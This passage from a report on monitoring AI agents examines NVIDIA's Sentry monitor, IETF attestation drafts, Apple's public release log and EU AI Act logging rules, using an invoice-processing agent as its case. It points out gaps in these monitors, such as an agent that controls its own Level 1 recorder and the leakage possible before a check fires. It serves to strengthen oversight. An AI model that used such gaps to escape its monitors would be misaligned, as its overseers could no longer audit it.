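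The card is also a target because it reads decrypted traffic. An intruder who took it over could collect supplier data, prompts and any passwords the agent sends.

NVIDIA claims that Sentry can isolate and stop an agent within milliseconds and increase the number of agents a system supports by up to 20%, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026). Neither figure comes from an outside test. Even a few milliseconds can matter if Sentry checks a message only after letting it through. A connection of one gigabit per second can send 625 kilobytes in five milliseconds, enough for about 18,000 international bank account numbers.

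Sentry's separation from the server protects it from the agent, and perhaps from an intruder on the server. Separation alone does not protect the auditor from the company, which owns the card and chooses Sentry's rules. To protect the auditor, the card would have to attest to Sentry's programs, its rules, any classifier it uses and the key that signs its records.

NVIDIA says that Sentry provides "tamper-evident traceability", and the summary of its October post mentions "attested telemetry", but neither phrase specifies which measurements a verifier should expect. NVIDIA does have a general procedure for attesting its devices, described in *NVIDIA Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* (2026), which uses CoRIM, the IETF's draft format for reference values. Version 5.0 of that guide appeared in March, six months before Sentry's launch, and its revision history lists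 BlueField-3 but not BlueField-4. The guide therefore shows that NVIDIA has some of the necessary parts, but it does not show that an outsider can verify a running copy of Sentry.

No independent evaluation of Sentry appears to have been published by late October 2026. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* noted at the launch that NVIDIA had given few details about how Sentry contains an agent, and that Sentry was available only on NVIDIA's own servers. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* points out that NVIDIA supplies both the hardware that runs the agents and the hardware that monitors them, and considers it an open question whether Sentry can reliably detect all unwanted behaviour. Help Net Security reports that the banks BBVA and Santander are exploring the architecture.

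### Draft standards at the IETF

The IETF's website hosts drafts as well as standards. Anyone can submit an individual draft, which lapses after about six months unless its author renews it. A working group may adopt and revise a draft, but only some adopted drafts become RFCs.

The SEAT working group deals with attestation in secure channels. It has adopted a draft by Mihalcea on goals and use cases, which sets requirements for a protocol but does not define one. A finished protocol would help the testing firm confirm that its connection ends at the attested server.

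Most proposals about agents' records are individual drafts, like Sokolov's. The IETF draft *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) proposes a common structure for records of agents' conversations. It uses the RATS architecture to support claims about how a conversation was recorded, and SCITT to make the record auditable.

Another individual draft at the IETF defines three levels for the component that enforces an agent's permissions and records its actions. At Level 1 the component is a library in an application, at Level 2 it is an isolated process, and at Level 3 it runs in attested hardware. An auditor could specify one of these levels in a contract. If the contract required only compliance with the draft, the company could choose Level 1, where an agent that took over the application might also control the component.

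*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format with required fields for the agent's identity, action type, outcome and trust level. A hash chain links the records, but signatures are optional, so a company that follows the format still needs an outside anchor to make its log credible.

| Document | Status | Role of attestation |
|---|---|---|
| RATS architecture, EAT | Published RFCs | Roles, and a format for attestation evidence and results |
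| SCITT architecture | Published RFC | A log for signed statements, whether or not the signer is attested |
| AR4SI | Working group draft | A vocabulary for the verifier's results |
| Mihalcea's use cases | Working group draft | Goals for attestation in secure connections |
| Sokolov's action records | Individual draft | Links an action to a platform's attestation |
| *Verifiable ACRs* | Individual draft | Supports claims about how a conversation was recorded |
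| Three-level recorder | Individual draft | Part of the highest level only |
| Sharif's log format | Individual draft | The basic protection is a hash chain |

AgenTrust developed TRACE outside the IETF as a profile of EAT. TRACE's envelope is a published standard, but the IETF has not necessarily reviewed TRACE's own fields.

### Reference values that outsiders can check

All of these designs need a list of approved software that the company cannot quietly change. Apple's Private Cloud Compute shows how a large service can publish one. Apple introduced it in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. It works as follows:

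1. Apple enters the measurement of each production release in a public, append-only log.
2. A server attests to the software it is running.
3. The user's device encrypts its request only for servers whose measurements appear in the log.
4. Researchers can download the published software, compute its measurement, compare it with the log and examine how the software behaves.

The device acts as the relying party and refuses to send data unless the check succeeds. Apple could still release harmful software, but devices would not accept it until Apple had entered its measurement in the log. The monitor's publisher in the invoice case could log its releases in the same way. If the company persuaded the publisher to approve a version with weaker rules, the auditor could see the new version in the log and examine what had changed.

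Apple owns and operates the servers, as the company does in the invoice case. Apple says that several of its teams check each server's hardware before issuing a certificate for the server's keys, and that an outside observer monitors the process. An auditor could ask for a similar observer when the testing firm registers the company's server.

Anthropic's 2025 paper on confidential inference, written with the security firm Pattern Labs, is a design study and does not describe a service at Apple's scale. Its basic idea is to keep a user's data and the model's weights encrypted outside a trusted execution environment (TEE), and to release the decryption keys only after the TEE proves that it is running approved software. An independent key service could similarly withhold the password to the database of bank details until the monitor passed attestation. The company would then have a practical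 reason to keep the approved version running.

### What the law asks of the recorder

Vendors and draft standards often cite the EU AI Act as a reason to adopt their formats. Sharif's draft cites the Act's requirement that high-risk AI systems record events automatically. AgenTrust matches its records of individual decisions to Article 12, on record-keeping, and its use of a TEE to Article 15, which covers cybersecurity. AgenTrust's mappings are the project's own interpretation and do not amount to a regulator's approval.

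Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Other articles require companies to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 15 calls for cybersecurity that suits the circumstances and the risks. None of these provisions explicitly requires remote attestation, a TEE or a recorder outside the operator's control. An attested monitor could help a company meet these requirements, but so could an ordinary log with good access controls.

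An agent that handles supplier invoices may not be subject to these duties, because the Act's high-risk categories cover uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. The guide from NIST, NSA and CISA recommends secure monitors more directly, but it is voluntary.

The auditor would therefore have to put the requirement in a contract before March. The contract could name the approved measurements and the server's registered key, and require a record for every call and a list of every gateway the company runs. It should also specify what happens when a check fails or a record is missing. Otherwise, the company could provide incomplete records in April without breaking the agreement.
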